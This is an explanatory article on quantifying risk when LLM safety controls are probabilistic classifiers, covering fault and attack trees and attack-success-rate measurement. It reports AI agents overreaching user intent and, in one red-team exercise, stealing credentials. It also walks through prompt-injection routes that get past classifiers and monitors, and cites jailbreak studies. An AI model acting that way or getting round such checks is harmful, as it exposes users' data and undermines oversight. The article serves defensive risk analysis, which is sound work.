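# Security risk analysis when the safety controls are probabilistic classifiers

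## What is a probabilistic safety control, and why does it complicate risk analysis?

In a security risk analysis, an analyst works out how an attacker could harm a system, how likely each kind of harm is, and how far the system's defences reduce it. Security engineers call these defences controls, a term that covers any mechanism that prevents, detects or limits an attack. They developed their methods around controls that apply fixed rules to permit or forbid an action, such as password checks and file permissions. Systems built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large bodies of text to interpret and produce language, often depend on classifiers instead. A classifier is a trained model that reads a piece of text or a proposed action and estimates whether an attack is under way. It is a probabilistic control because it catches most attacks but misses some, so the analyst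 also has to account for its failure rate.

Much of the recent evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it and the model treats it as an instruction. Microsoft (2025) describes the indirect form, in which someone other than the user plants the text in a web page, an email, a shared document or the output of another program. A model that follows the planted text may send the user's data to the attacker or use the user's permissions in ways the user never intended.

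### Threat models and residual risk

A threat model describes what a system has to protect, who might attack it, and how. Teams write one early so that they can decide what to defend before an incident occurs. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises starting with the assets, and only then asking who the adversary is, what they want, and how the system could help them. The model should also cover accidents, since a system can do harm without an attacker.

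Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why Claude Code, a programming agent that carries out tasks by running commands and calling other software, might take a dangerous action. The agent may understand the user's goal but go further than the user would allow, misjudge what an action will affect, be redirected by planted instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see the fourth in practice. Each cause leads to a different set of dangerous actions, and a classifier can miss a different share of each set. Anthropic tuned its own classifier to the first two causes, overreach and honest mistakes, because it had examples of those.

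The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk remaining after security measures are in place. A quantitative analysis expresses it as expected harm, which is how often each unwanted outcome still happens multiplied by how much harm it does. A leak that costs $200,000 and happens on average once in ten years contributes $20,000 a year.

According to Microsoft, traditional threat modelling assumed that a team could mitigate a risk completely, whereas some residual risk is expected in AI systems. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), likewise warns that no product will fully remove the risk of prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes an NCSC staff member as saying that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk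 may be a poor use for an LLM. Applying that test requires some estimate of how large the remaining risk is.

Microsoft, however, objects to ranking risks by multiplying impact and likelihood. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product, so its low probability is falsely reassuring. An analyst can partly answer this objection by counting harms per year instead of per interaction, which accounts for volume. But this doesn't address outcomes so bad that a team should rule them out whatever their frequency. Microsoft wants threat models to identify those outcomes early.

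### From a score to a verdict

A classifier usually produces a score, for instance a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the input looks more like an attack. The operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks any input that scores above it.

Attacks and legitimate documents overlap in their scores, so wherever the operator sets the threshold, some attacks fall below it and some legitimate documents fall above it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that classifiers for prompt injection raise many false alarms on legitimate questions about prompt injection, which share the vocabulary of the attack. The miss rate is the share of attacks in a stated population that the control lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it blocks or flags. Machine-learning papers call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. The invented figures below show one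 classifier at three thresholds, each tested on the same 1,000 planted instructions and 10,000 ordinary documents.

| Operating threshold | Planted instructions missed | Miss rate | Ordinary documents blocked | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 2% | 600 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 170 | 17% | 10 | 0.1% |

A miss rate quoted alone therefore means little. With the threshold at zero the classifier would miss nothing and block all incoming work.

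Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 10,000 ordinary documents arrive in a week, along with ten that carry planted instructions. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches nine or ten of the attacks and blocks about 100 ordinary documents, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) argues that detectors need an extremely low false-alarm rate to be useful, and that the rates of many existing detectors are too high.

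Anthropic's auto mode shows the same trade-off in a deployed product. It replaces the prompts in which Claude Code asks the user to approve a command. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, examines each command, and a slower second stage reconsiders only those the filter flagged. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's employees, Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 8.5% for the filter alone and 0.4% for both stages together. On 52 real cases of overreach, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage can only add misses, because it can release commands that the filter flagged but never examines those that the filter passed. Anthropic accepted the extra misses to keep the tool practical to use.

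### Fixed rules and learned judgements

One way to stop an AI assistant from emailing secrets to a stranger is to permit email only to recipients on a list. A short program checks each address against the list and blocks email to any unlisted address, however persuasive the text that led the assistant to write it. Anyone who reads the list can predict the result. Another way is to use a classifier that checks whether the content of each email looks malicious. The classifier can handle recipients nobody foresaw, and it may stop a harmful message to a listed colleague, which the rule would allow. But nobody can tell from the classifier's internals which emails it will let through.

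The rule is a deterministic control. It always gives the same verdict on the same input, for a reason that a person can inspect. Microsoft calls a defence deterministic if it can guarantee that a particular attack will not succeed, even in a system that contains an LLM, and probabilistic if it makes an attack less likely without stopping every instance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) divides the research literature similarly and places injection detectors among the defences that offer no guarantee.

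The word "probabilistic" can mislead. Microsoft traces the uncertainty to randomness inside the system, such as the sampling an LLM uses to pick its next word, but many classifiers have no such randomness and return the same score for the same text every time. For these classifiers, a 5% miss rate means that 5% of some population of malicious emails get through, not that each email has a 5% chance of getting through on each attempt. The emails that get through will do so again if resent, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

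A fixed rule does not necessarily provide a useful guarantee either. Some detectors search text for known attack phrases. They are precise on those phrases, as *Beyond Pattern Matching* notes, but they miss reworded attacks. The rule guarantees only that no document containing a listed phrase gets in, and the defender wanted a broader guarantee.

Four properties distinguish a classifier's errors in a risk analysis. The errors are expected, nobody can list them in advance, their rate depends on who is attacking, and that rate changes when the model or the traffic changes.

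A classifier that passes a malicious email may be performing exactly as its makers measured, whereas a recipient list that lets an unlisted address through is broken and needs repair. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* states that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate." In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain that this unsettles security engineers because classical security rests on a trusted computing base, a small set of components that enforce a property without exception. One example is the hardware setting that stops a processor from running data as if it were code. They ask the reader to imagine memory protection built on a setting that worked only with some probability. A monitor that correctly refuses forbidden access 99% of the time lets an attacker through the other 1% of the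 time. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler (2025) concluded that such filters are a supplementary defence and should not serve as a security boundary.

An analyst cannot list all of a classifier's errors, because there are too many possible texts to check and no short description covers the misclassified ones. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that an LLM will always enforce a policy, and that attackers can search systematically for harmful inputs that look benign. They suspect that provable defences built on an LLM are impossible. The analyst therefore has to use an error rate estimated from a sample, whereas for the recipient rule they could use the list itself.

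That rate applies only to a particular population of attacks. The two-stage system that missed 17% of real overreach missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft. *Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports miss rates of 11% on dangerous commands inserted into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers and 7% on adversarial attacks built by the safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic warns readers not to treat the 7% as the rate on real traffic. It had improved the classifier by then, so the population may not be the only reason these later figures differ from the earlier ones, but the 17% and the 5.7% describe the same system. The way a harmful request reaches the model can matter more than these differences. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request, and Claude stole credentials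 in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that the request came from the user, so a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had nothing anomalous to catch.

Measured error rates also become outdated. After Apollo's first round of attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The update was a clear improvement, but an analyst could not have updated a list of missed attacks just by removing those now caught. Error rates can also change without a software update, because attackers' methods and legitimate traffic change. For example, both error rates may change when a firm starts to receive documents in a new language.

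### How fixed rules fail

Deterministic controls fail through bugs, gaps and wrong specifications. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had answered whether they trusted the project. The rule was sound, but the program applied it too late. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a list of approved internet destinations worked as specified, but an outside researcher showed that data could still get out. The list included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker can also hold an account, and the rule checked only the destination, not the account.

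Lists also go out of date. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes how a trusted domain on a Salesforce list had expired, and researchers registered it for about five dollars. And a rule protects only the routes where someone has installed it.

An analyst should therefore not enter a failure probability of zero for a deterministic control. But once someone finds the flaw in a fixed rule, they can say which inputs get through and why, and can usually fix it. For example, Anthropic's proxy now passes only requests that carry the session's own credentials. A classifier with a 5% miss rate, by contrast, still misses 5% of the inputs it should catch after everyone understands the problem. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) recommends combining both kinds of control. How much to rely on each depends partly on the rates from the risk analysis.

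### The office assistant

A small invented system illustrates the difficulties. A firm gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming documents and can send files. The outcome to prevent, called the top event, is that the assistant sends a confidential file to an outsider. The attacker has no account at the firm but can get the assistant to read a document containing a planted instruction.

Two classifiers serve as controls. An incoming-text classifier scans each document before the assistant reads it, and an action judge examines each transfer before it goes out. Anthropic's auto mode has a similar arrangement, with one check on what the agent reads and another on what it does. The assistant's model also provides some protection because it does not obey every planted instruction. Attackers can also use calendar entries, which the assistant reads but which were never connected to the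 incoming-text classifier. All the rates are invented, and each applies only to attacks that have got past the earlier steps.

| Step | Incoming document | Calendar entry |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming-text classifier misses the instruction | 5% | no scan |
| Model obeys an instruction that reaches it | 20% | 20% |
| Action judge misses the resulting transfer | 10% | 10% |

Out of 1,000 documents with planted instructions, 50 pass the classifier, the model follows the instructions in 10 of those, and one transfer gets past the action judge. Out of 1,000 unscanned calendar entries with planted instructions, the model follows 200, and 20 files leave the firm. An attack through the calendar is therefore twenty times as likely to succeed, and improving the incoming-text classifier would not make that route safer. An attack tree or a fault tree, which are diagrams of how separate events lead to one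 outcome, would show both routes.

The arithmetic is easy, but almost everything in it is open to challenge. The 5% comes from a test on one collection of planted instructions, and the firm's actual attackers may write quite different ones. Multiplying the rates assumes that the controls fail independently, which may be false. If the instructions that get past the classifier are the subtle ones, they may also produce the transfers that the action judge is least likely to recognise. The judge's 10% miss rate, if the firm measured it on ordinary test cases, would then be too low for them. The figures may also be imprecise. If the 5% rests on five misses in a test of 100 instructions, the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%, and the estimate of one leak in 1,000 attempts would change with it.

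## Where does a classifier go in an attack tree or fault tree?

Fault trees and attack trees both start from the outcome to prevent and work backwards to the events that could cause it. Reliability engineers developed fault trees for equipment that breaks by chance, and security engineers drew similar trees for deliberate attacks. A classifier involves both kinds of failure, because it fails at a measurable rate, as a valve does, but an attacker chooses its inputs.

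### Fault trees and event trees

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and Boeing soon applied it to civil aircraft. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) write in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early estimate of the chance of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them home was unacceptably low. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

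The method became established in reactor safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, which combined fault trees with event trees to estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. A review group later advised the NRC to use both kinds of tree more widely, and the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) followed that advice. The handbook was written for the NRC, which had been running a course on system safety and reliability since 1975. Stamatelatos and colleagues date the nuclear industry's own use of such methods from the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

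At the root of a fault tree is the top event, such as the office assistant's leak of a confidential file. Gates connect it to its causes. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. With a probability for each basic event, the analyst can calculate upwards one gate at a time:

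- AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula uses complements because the output is absent only when every input is absent. Two inputs at 10% each give 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Adding them would give 20%, because the sum double-counts the cases where both occur. The AND and OR formulas both require independent inputs, meaning that whether one occurs does not change the probability of another.

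A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if the remaining events would no longer be enough after removing any one of them. For an attack through a document, the office assistant has one minimal cut set with three members: the incoming-text classifier misses the instruction, the model obeys it, and the action judge misses the transfer. Analysts can list the minimal cut sets before they have any probabilities, and a set with only one member is a single point of failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that scenarios made of several frequent and nearly harmless events are often more dangerous than rare individual mishaps. Classifier misses fit this description, since most do no harm unless another control also fails.

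An event tree runs in the opposite direction. It starts from an initiating event, such as the arrival of a planted instruction, and splits at each control according to whether the control works. Each path is a possible sequence of events, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. Nuclear engineers combine the two, using fault trees to calculate the probability that each safety system in an event tree fails when needed.

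### Attack trees

Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) presented security engineers with a similar diagram. The root is the attacker's goal, and the nodes beneath it are ways of reaching that goal or steps towards it. In his example, the goal is to open a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so they sit under an OR node. Eavesdropping on the owner, which is one way to learn the combination, is an AND node because the attacker must both listen in and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

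In the simplest version, the analyst marks each leaf as possible or impossible and carries the marks up to the root. This works well for deterministic controls. If the office assistant could send files only to listed recipients, the step "send the file to a stranger" would be impossible as long as the rule held. A classifier leaves that step possible whether its miss rate is 5% or 95%, so the step gets the same mark in both cases.

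Schneier also assigned values to the nodes. When the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. The cheapest way into his safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, at $20,000. If paying that person more raised the price of the bribe by $60,000, to $80,000, the attacker would switch to threats, which cost $60,000, so the cheapest attack would cost only $40,000 more than before.

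A fault tree does not have to account for an attacker's choices, because strengthening a valve does not lead it to fail in some other way instead. An attack tree does, and Schneier insists that the analyst combine the tree with knowledge of the attacker's skill, access, money and willingness to take risks. He also lists the probability of success and the likelihood that someone will try as values that could be assigned to a node. A classifier's miss rate contributes to the probability of success but not to the likelihood of an attempt, which the analyst has to estimate from other evidence.

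### Basic event, defence node or branch

The most direct way to include a classifier is as a basic event, "the control misses", under an AND gate. The attack succeeds if the attacker does their part and the control misses. Standard fault-tree software can model this without modification, and the classifier appears in the cut sets alongside every other failure.

But the number goes into the tree without the conditions it was measured under. An entry of 5% for the incoming-text classifier does not show which attacks it was measured on or at what operating threshold. The tree also leaves out false alarms, so lowering the threshold would seem to have no downside.

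A component's failure probability in a fault tree usually covers a period of time, such as a flight hour, but a classifier's miss rate is a probability per attack. To estimate leaks per year, the analyst also needs the number of attempts per year. If attackers plant 50 instructions a year in the calendar and 2% of them succeed, the firm should expect one leak a year. If they have the resources for 500 attempts, it should expect ten with the same classifier.

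An attack-defence tree extends an attack tree with nodes for the defender's controls, each attached to the step it opposes. Some versions also have nodes for the attacker's ways of defeating those controls. Analysts can switch a defence node on or off to see which routes it affects, which is harder when the control is one basic event among many. Both approaches can give the same probability. If a step has a 20% chance of success and the judge catches 90% of the transfers that reach it, attaching the judge to that step reduces the chance to 20% × (1 − 0.90), or 2%, the same result as putting "the judge misses" under an AND gate with the step.

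A defence node doesn't show how strong the defence is unless the analyst adds a value to it. In a purely logical tree, an active defence removes the step it opposes, which overstates the protection a classifier gives. If the analyst adds a value such as 90%, the same questions arise as for the basic event about the population of attacks and the number of attempts. Defence nodes also encourage the analyst to assume that a control covers a whole step, when it may cover only one route to it. For example, the incoming-text classifier opposes the step "get the assistant to read a planted instruction", but only when the instruction is in a document.

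In an event tree, the classifier is a branching point with one branch for a catch and another for a miss. The office assistant gives these outcomes for a single attempt:

| How the attempt ends | Incoming document | Calendar entry |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming-text classifier blocks it | 95% | no scan |
| Model ignores the instruction | 4% | 80% |
| Action judge blocks the transfer | 0.9% | 18% |
| A confidential file leaves the firm | 0.1% | 2% |

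The first three rows are all failures for the attacker, so a fault tree would treat them alike, but the difference matters to the firm because it affects whether anyone notices the attack. A classifier that blocks something can raise an alarm, but when the model ignores an instruction, nobody may notice. About 96% of attempts through documents would produce an alarm, against 18% of attempts through the calendar. The calendar gives an attacker both a better chance of success and more room to practise unnoticed.

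Like the office assistant's rates, the figure on each branch of an event tree is a conditional probability that applies only to the attacks that reach that branch. Multiplying these probabilities along a path is correct whether or not the controls are independent. They are hard to measure, though, because the firm has to test the judge on transfers caused by instructions that the classifier missed and the model obeyed. Out of 1,000 test documents, only about ten would reach the judge. Firms often test each classifier separately on its own collection of attacks, but multiplying those rates assumes that the controls are independent.

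One pass through an event tree represents one attempt against fixed controls. If an attacker sees an attempt fail and rewrites it, the analyst would need another tree, with different probabilities, for the second attempt.

### Solving the office-assistant tree

The full tree for the office assistant has an OR gate at the top with one AND gate beneath it for each route. The AND gates give the success rates already found, 0.1% for the document route and 2% for the calendar route.

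Suppose an attacker plants one instruction in a document and another in a calendar entry. If the outcomes are independent, the OR formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.999 × 0.98, or about 2.1%, that at least one attack succeeds. But independence is doubtful, because the same model reads both texts and the same judge examines both transfers. If the wording is the same, a model that follows it in the document may also follow it in the calendar entry, and a judge that allows one transfer may allow the other.

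In the extreme case, the model and the judge behave identically on both routes. "The model obeys" is then a single event that appears in two places in the tree, and so is "the judge misses". Analysts call these repeated basic events. With S for a miss by the incoming-text classifier, M for obedience by the model and J for a miss by the judge, the top event is:

(S and M and J) or (M and J) = (M and J)

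The attacker's chance of success is 0.20 × 0.10, or exactly 2.0%. The document adds nothing to it, because the document can succeed only when the calendar entry also succeeds. The cut sets simplify in the same way. The set {S, M, J} contains {M, J}, so it is not minimal and the analyst discards it. Discarding it would be wrong if some attackers used only documents. The analyst would then add the choice of route as a basic event, and each route would keep its own minimal cut set.

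The gate-by-gate calculation gave 2.1% because it treated each appearance of M and J as a separate event. The analyst can avoid this error by simplifying the logic before putting in any numbers, as above. Stamatelatos and colleagues also describe binary decision diagrams, with which the analyst takes one event at a time and works out the rest of the tree for each outcome. EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), training material from a US electric power research institute, describes a list of cut sets as an approximate solution to a fault tree. Adding up the cut sets' probabilities, for instance, counts their overlaps more than once. For the two independent attempts, the sum is 2.1%, an error of only 0.002 percentage points.

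Dependence between the two attempts hardly matters in this example because the calendar accounts for nearly all the risk. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is between 2.0%, the calendar's chance alone, and 2.1%, the sum of the two. Dependence would matter much more if the assistant had ten unscanned routes, each with a 2% chance of success. If an attacker tried each route once, the chance of at least one success would be 18% if the outcomes were independent, but only 2% if the model and the judge gave the same result on all ten. Assuming independence would overstate the risk in that case, but it understates the risk when a repeated event lies beneath an AND gate.

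The choice between these assumptions also affects how much each control appears to help. Without the incoming-text classifier, both routes would succeed 2% of the time. For an attacker who tries both, the total would rise from 2.1% to about 4.0% under independence. With identical behaviour it would stay at 2.0%, so the classifier would not reduce that attacker's chance of success. Halving the judge's miss rate would roughly halve the total under either assumption, because the judge belongs to every cut set. EPRI teaches analysts to use cut sets to calculate importance measures, which quantify how much each basic event contributes.

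### Scored trees for a healthcare assistant

Recent studies of LLM systems have adopted these trees but mostly fill them with scores instead of probabilities. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, analyse an assistant that answers medical questions, reads patients' records and calls outside services. They rate likelihood from 1 for rare to 5 for almost certain, rate impact from 1 to 5 as well, and multiply the two. For the goal of interfering with medical procedures they assess four risks:

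| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The likelihood depends on how much clinical knowledge and technical skill an attack requires. Each risk takes its score from the most plausible path in the tree. Misdiagnosis gets a 4 because an attacker can inject instructions directly without medical expertise or special access, whereas tampering with the model would take far more. Another path could become the most plausible if the hospital strengthened the assistant's interface.

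A miss rate has no obvious place in this scheme. A likelihood of 4 means that known techniques exist and moderate mitigations are present. A classifier that missed 30% of attacks and one that missed 3% might both count as moderate mitigations.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) draws attack-defence trees for the same kind of assistant and scores them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that security teams use to rate software flaws. A CVSS rating includes an exploitability score, which multiplies four factors: how close the attacker must get to the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to take part. The paper gives each attack step the score of a published vulnerability that resembles it. An OR node takes the highest score among its children, since the attacker will choose the easiest option.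 An AND node takes the lowest, since the hardest step limits the whole attack.

Without defences, the prompt-injection path has an exploitability score of 3.89, the maximum. Guardrails that clean up the text or separate instructions from data raise the attack's complexity from low to high, which lowers the score to 2.22. If a person must also approve important actions, the score for the injection step falls to 1.62. Monitoring and logging leave the score unchanged, on the reasoning that detecting an attack afterwards does not make it any harder to succeed once.

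The score falls 43%, from 3.89 to 2.22, solely because the complexity label changes from low to high. It would fall by the same amount whether the guardrail stopped half of all injections or 99% of them. CVSS has only two levels of complexity, so a second guardrail on the same step doesn't lower the score further once complexity is high.

The AND rule has a similar effect on defences at different steps. Strengthening every way of gaining access to the assistant's input lowers the path score to 1.62. Adding human approval at the injection step as well leaves it at 1.62, because access is still one of the lowest-scoring steps. The paper presents this as an advantage, since it helps an organisation avoid paying for controls that do not lower the score. But if reviewers rejected half of the harmful actions that reached them, half as many attacks would succeed, so a control that does not lower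 the score may still be worth paying for.

Another of the paper's rules can lower a score when it should not. The complexity of the injection step depends on whether most ways of gaining access are easy or hard, and a tie counts as hard. The paper calls the tie rule conservative, although it makes the attack look less feasible. If an analyst has found one easy way in and then finds a hard one, the tie makes the injection step hard, so the path's score can fall even though the attacker can still use the easy way. Under the probability formula for an OR gate, adding an option can never make success less likely.

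### MATRA's two readings

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) gives controls a more explicit place. It starts with the assets an organisation wants to protect and the harm if each is compromised, then builds an attack tree for each serious outcome. For every attack vector, the analyst judges whether the attacker has the necessary skill and rates the residual success likelihood (the chance that the vector works despite the existing controls) as low, moderate or high. A lookup table combines the two judgements into one level.

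In the case study, a developer runs an online booking business with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, send messages and query the customer database. A malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions to extract other customers' records. To succeed, the attacker must both manipulate the agent and get the data out. Each objective takes the level of its easiest vector, and the whole attack takes the lower of the two levels.

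The default configuration has a risk of 9, the top of the scale. Cutting off network access for the agent's commands leaves the risk at 9 because the agent can still send data out by email or in chat messages. Limiting email to a list of permitted recipients and filtering data-carrying links out of the agent's replies would lower the risk to 3. The chance of manipulating the agent stays high in all of these configurations because the agent is supposed to read customer emails.

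Van hamme and colleagues recommend reading the tree in two ways. The weakest-link reading covers only the easiest path. The full-surface reading covers every feasible vector, so an analyst can see when several comparable paths add up to a serious risk. The network restriction shows why both are useful, because closing an exit improves the full-surface result but leaves the weakest-link rating unchanged. An analyst using the weakest-link reading on the office assistant would look only at the calendar.

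The method also covers accidents. In one scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and the agent writes a database command that omits the "unpaid" condition, so paid bookings are cancelled too. The risk is 6 by default and 3 if the agent can only read the database. A measured error rate would be easier to use here than in the email attack, because nobody is choosing requests to provoke the mistake.

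The controls that lower the ratings in these scenarios restrict what the agent can do, for example through the recipient list and read-only access. The paper describes such restrictions as the most effective defences because current methods cannot eliminate prompt injection. An injection classifier would enter the tree through the residual success likelihood. The analyst would have to decide whether a 5% miss rate counts as low or moderate, because the three-level scale has no rule for this.

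### What ordinal scores can support

The levels in MATRA and the 1-to-5 ratings are ordinal, so they give an order but not the distance between levels. CVSS scores have decimals, but Nagaraja and Bahsi describe theirs as mainly a tool for ranking and comparison. Most attack branches in their study have the same overall severity, 7.5 out of 10, but they warn against treating those branches as equivalent.

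Ranking is a reasonable aim early in a design, when nobody has test results. But the ranking can be wrong if the analyst takes the lowest value along a path instead of multiplying the values. The table below applies both rules to the office assistant and to a hypothetical third route where the only barrier is a classifier with a 4% miss rate.

| Route | Chance of success at each step | Product | Lowest value |
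|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming document | 5%, 20%, 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Calendar entry | 20%, 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Single classifier | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Multiplying the values along each route makes the single classifier the most dangerous route and the document by far the least dangerous. Using only the lowest value on each route makes the single classifier look safest. This second method ignores the combined effect of several barriers, so a short route with one good control can look safer than a long route with several weaker ones.

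Taking the lowest of the steps' success probabilities is exact when success at the hardest step guarantees success at all the others. This may be roughly true when skill decides the outcome, since someone able to find an unknown software flaw can presumably manage the easier steps too. The method suits deterministic controls, which an attacker either can or cannot get around. It is less suitable for classifiers, because an instruction that gets past one may still fail at the next. Multiplying the probabilities is exact when the steps are independent. Real classifiers probably fall between these two cases, and only testing them on the same attacks can show where.

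Taking the highest value at an OR node has the reverse problem and can underestimate risk. Ten routes that each have a 2% chance of success would get the same rating as one, although trying all ten could raise the attacker's chance to 18%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They offer the full-surface reading as a partial remedy and leave a formal method for combining paths to future work.

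Multiplying ordinal ratings also produces scores that are hard to compare. On the healthcare scale, an unlikely attack with catastrophic impact scores 2 × 5 = 10, and an almost certain attack with minor impact scores 5 × 2 = 10. The first could cause deaths and the second a few easily corrected errors, and nothing in the scale justifies treating them as equal. A new classifier that cut successful attacks by a factor of ten would reduce expected harm by 90%, but it might only lower the likelihood rating from 4 to 3, taking the misdiagnosis score from 20 to 15, or leave the rating at 4.

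Ordinal scores can help a team find routes with no control, see which controls lie on many routes, and decide what to investigate first, though most of that value comes from drawing the tree. The team cannot use the scores to judge whether cutting a classifier's miss rate from 5% to 2% is worth the extra false alarms, or to estimate whether the firm should expect a leak every year or every century.

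A precise probability can hide a guess. Nobody has measured how often a competitor will target the office assistant, so writing 3% in that box would add no knowledge. Van hamme and colleagues keep their scales coarse to limit the effect of subjective judgement, and they suggest that data from attack testing could improve the ratings. A firm can add such data one node at a time. It can enter measured miss rates for its classifiers, calculate the chance of a leak for each attempt, and keep the number of attempts as a separate input marked as uncertain. It should record the attacks used in the test, the operating threshold and the number of tries allowed beside each rate, because the tree has no place for them.

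## What does a measured failure rate actually measure?

The 5% miss rate of the office assistant's incoming-text classifier applies only to the planted instructions that the firm used to test it. The rate also depends on the resources behind those attacks and on the rule for deciding what counted as a success. An attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that an attacker achieves in a test, as judged by the testers, depends on the same conditions. Changing any of them can change either rate even if the control stays the same.

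### Estimates and estimands

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares an ASR to the survival rate in a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know how future patients would do on each treatment. Statisticians call that unknown quantity the estimand, and the trial result is an estimate of it. Similarly, a firm that tests a classifier knows what happened to the test attacks and wants to know what will happen to later ones.

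To define what an ASR estimates, Chouldechova and colleagues propose a probabilistic threat model. They develop it for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. It has three parts:

- The success criterion, s, gives the correct verdict on whether a response is harmful. It is an ideal, like the ruling of an expert applying a precise policy.
- The goal distribution, D, describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing.
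- The conditions, C, cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

The estimand, α, is the probability that an attack succeeds:

α = P[s(response, goal) = 1], for a goal drawn from D and attacked under C

Testers cannot observe s or D directly, so they replace s with a judge (a person, a simple program or another LLM) and D with a list of test requests. They also have to decide how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single verdict.

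For the office assistant, s would be 1 if a confidential file reached an outsider. D would describe which files attackers want, and C would specify that the attacker has no account at the firm, can plant one document, and never sees the classifier's verdict.

A measured failure rate can depend heavily on which attacker goals are tested. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes tests in which an AI agent came across planted instructions for five malicious tasks. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal and delete the user's five largest files. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks and was low for the theft of the large files. A firm that relied on the average would overestimate its risk of data theft and underestimate its risk from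 the easiest of the five tasks.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). Conceptual coherence requires that comparing the two estimands, the quantities the ASRs are meant to estimate, would answer the question being asked. Measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately measures its estimand.

Their example of incoherence comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. For the new method, Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request under various settings, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and had the judge evaluate it. For the older method, they generated a single response. The 89% therefore roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, whereas the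 31% estimates how often a single response succeeds. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

The two figures cannot show which method is better. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under nearly all the settings. The settings made responses more varied, which helped only when the attacker could choose from many of them. A firm would make the same mistake if it compared one supplier's miss rate for single attempts with another's for ten attempts.

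Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate LLM providers' usage policies. They reported that jailbreaks in the political activities category succeeded more than 80% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues, who use this as an example of invalid measurement, examined the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that correctly answered an acceptable question would have raised the reported failure rate. Adding more requests of the same kind would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

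Collections of planted instructions can have the same fault. Suppose the office assistant's classifier misses 50 of 1,000 test documents, and a reviewer finds that 20 of those 50 contain no working instruction. If the other 950 are all real attacks, the classifier missed 30 of 980 attacks, so its miss rate on that collection is 3.1% instead of 5%.

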